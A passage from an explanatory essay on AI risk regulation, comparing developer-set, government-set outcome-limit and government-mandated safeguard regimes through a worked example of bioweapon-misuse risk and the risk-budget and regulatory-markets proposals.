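| Developer sets the level, government checks | 8 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000, because the model has no extra safeguards |
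| Government sets the outcome limit, developer chooses safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | 4.5 in 10,000 until the developer finds and fixes the weakness |
| Government sets the limit and the safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | 4.5 in 10,000 until the government changes its requirements |

#### The developer sets the level and government checks

Suppose a developer sets its own risk limit at 10, and government testers find a serious error in its risk estimate. If the corrected estimate is 8, the release goes ahead because the risk is still below the limit. If it is 12, the developer must add safeguards or raise its limit. Norway's offshore industry works broadly in this way. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, a report for Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator, examines four approaches, including more extensive regulatory requirements. Government checking makes the estimate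 more reliable, but it does very little for someone who objects to the developer's limit.

#### Government sets the outcome limit and the developer translates it

The developer has to remove seven eighths of the risk but can choose how. It might find that vetting people who ask for advanced biology help costs $5 million a year, while monitoring every user is equally effective but costs $20 million. Caputo and colleagues call this the risk budget approach, and they expect it to encourage companies to develop cheaper and better safeguards.

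The government still has to check the estimate. If it accepted the developer's figure of 5 in 10,000, the developer would remove only four fifths of the risk. The true remaining risk would be 1.6 in 10,000, 60% above the limit.

Waiting to see whether an attack happens would not reveal the error, because at the permitted level the model would cause only one extra attack every 10,000 years on average. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators, which would compete to find better ways of achieving government-mandated outcomes. Governments could suspend the licences of those that failed. This could work well for frequent harms such as fraud, where a government can count failures. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so governments would have to judge private regulators by their methods, test results and near misses.

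#### Government sets both the limit and the safeguards

Inspectors can fairly easily confirm that a developer has installed a required safeguard. But if a weakness appears in the safeguard, the developer can still comply while the added risk is four and a half times the limit. A limit on outcomes would oblige the developer to act, but would also give it a reason not to look for weaknesses. Caputo and colleagues think mandatory safeguards may be preferable while knowledge about safeguards is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost and risk. To mandate safeguards, a regulator would need to know the best methods and keep its requirements current.

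A mixed arrangement would handle this case better than any of the three alone. The authority would set the outcome limit, require a few basic protections such as securing the model's files against theft, and leave the other safeguards to the developer. It would need enough skilled testers to challenge the developer's estimates and look for weaknesses after release. An authority without enough testers would do better to require more specific safeguards, even if they cost more, because its inspectors could at least check that they were in place.
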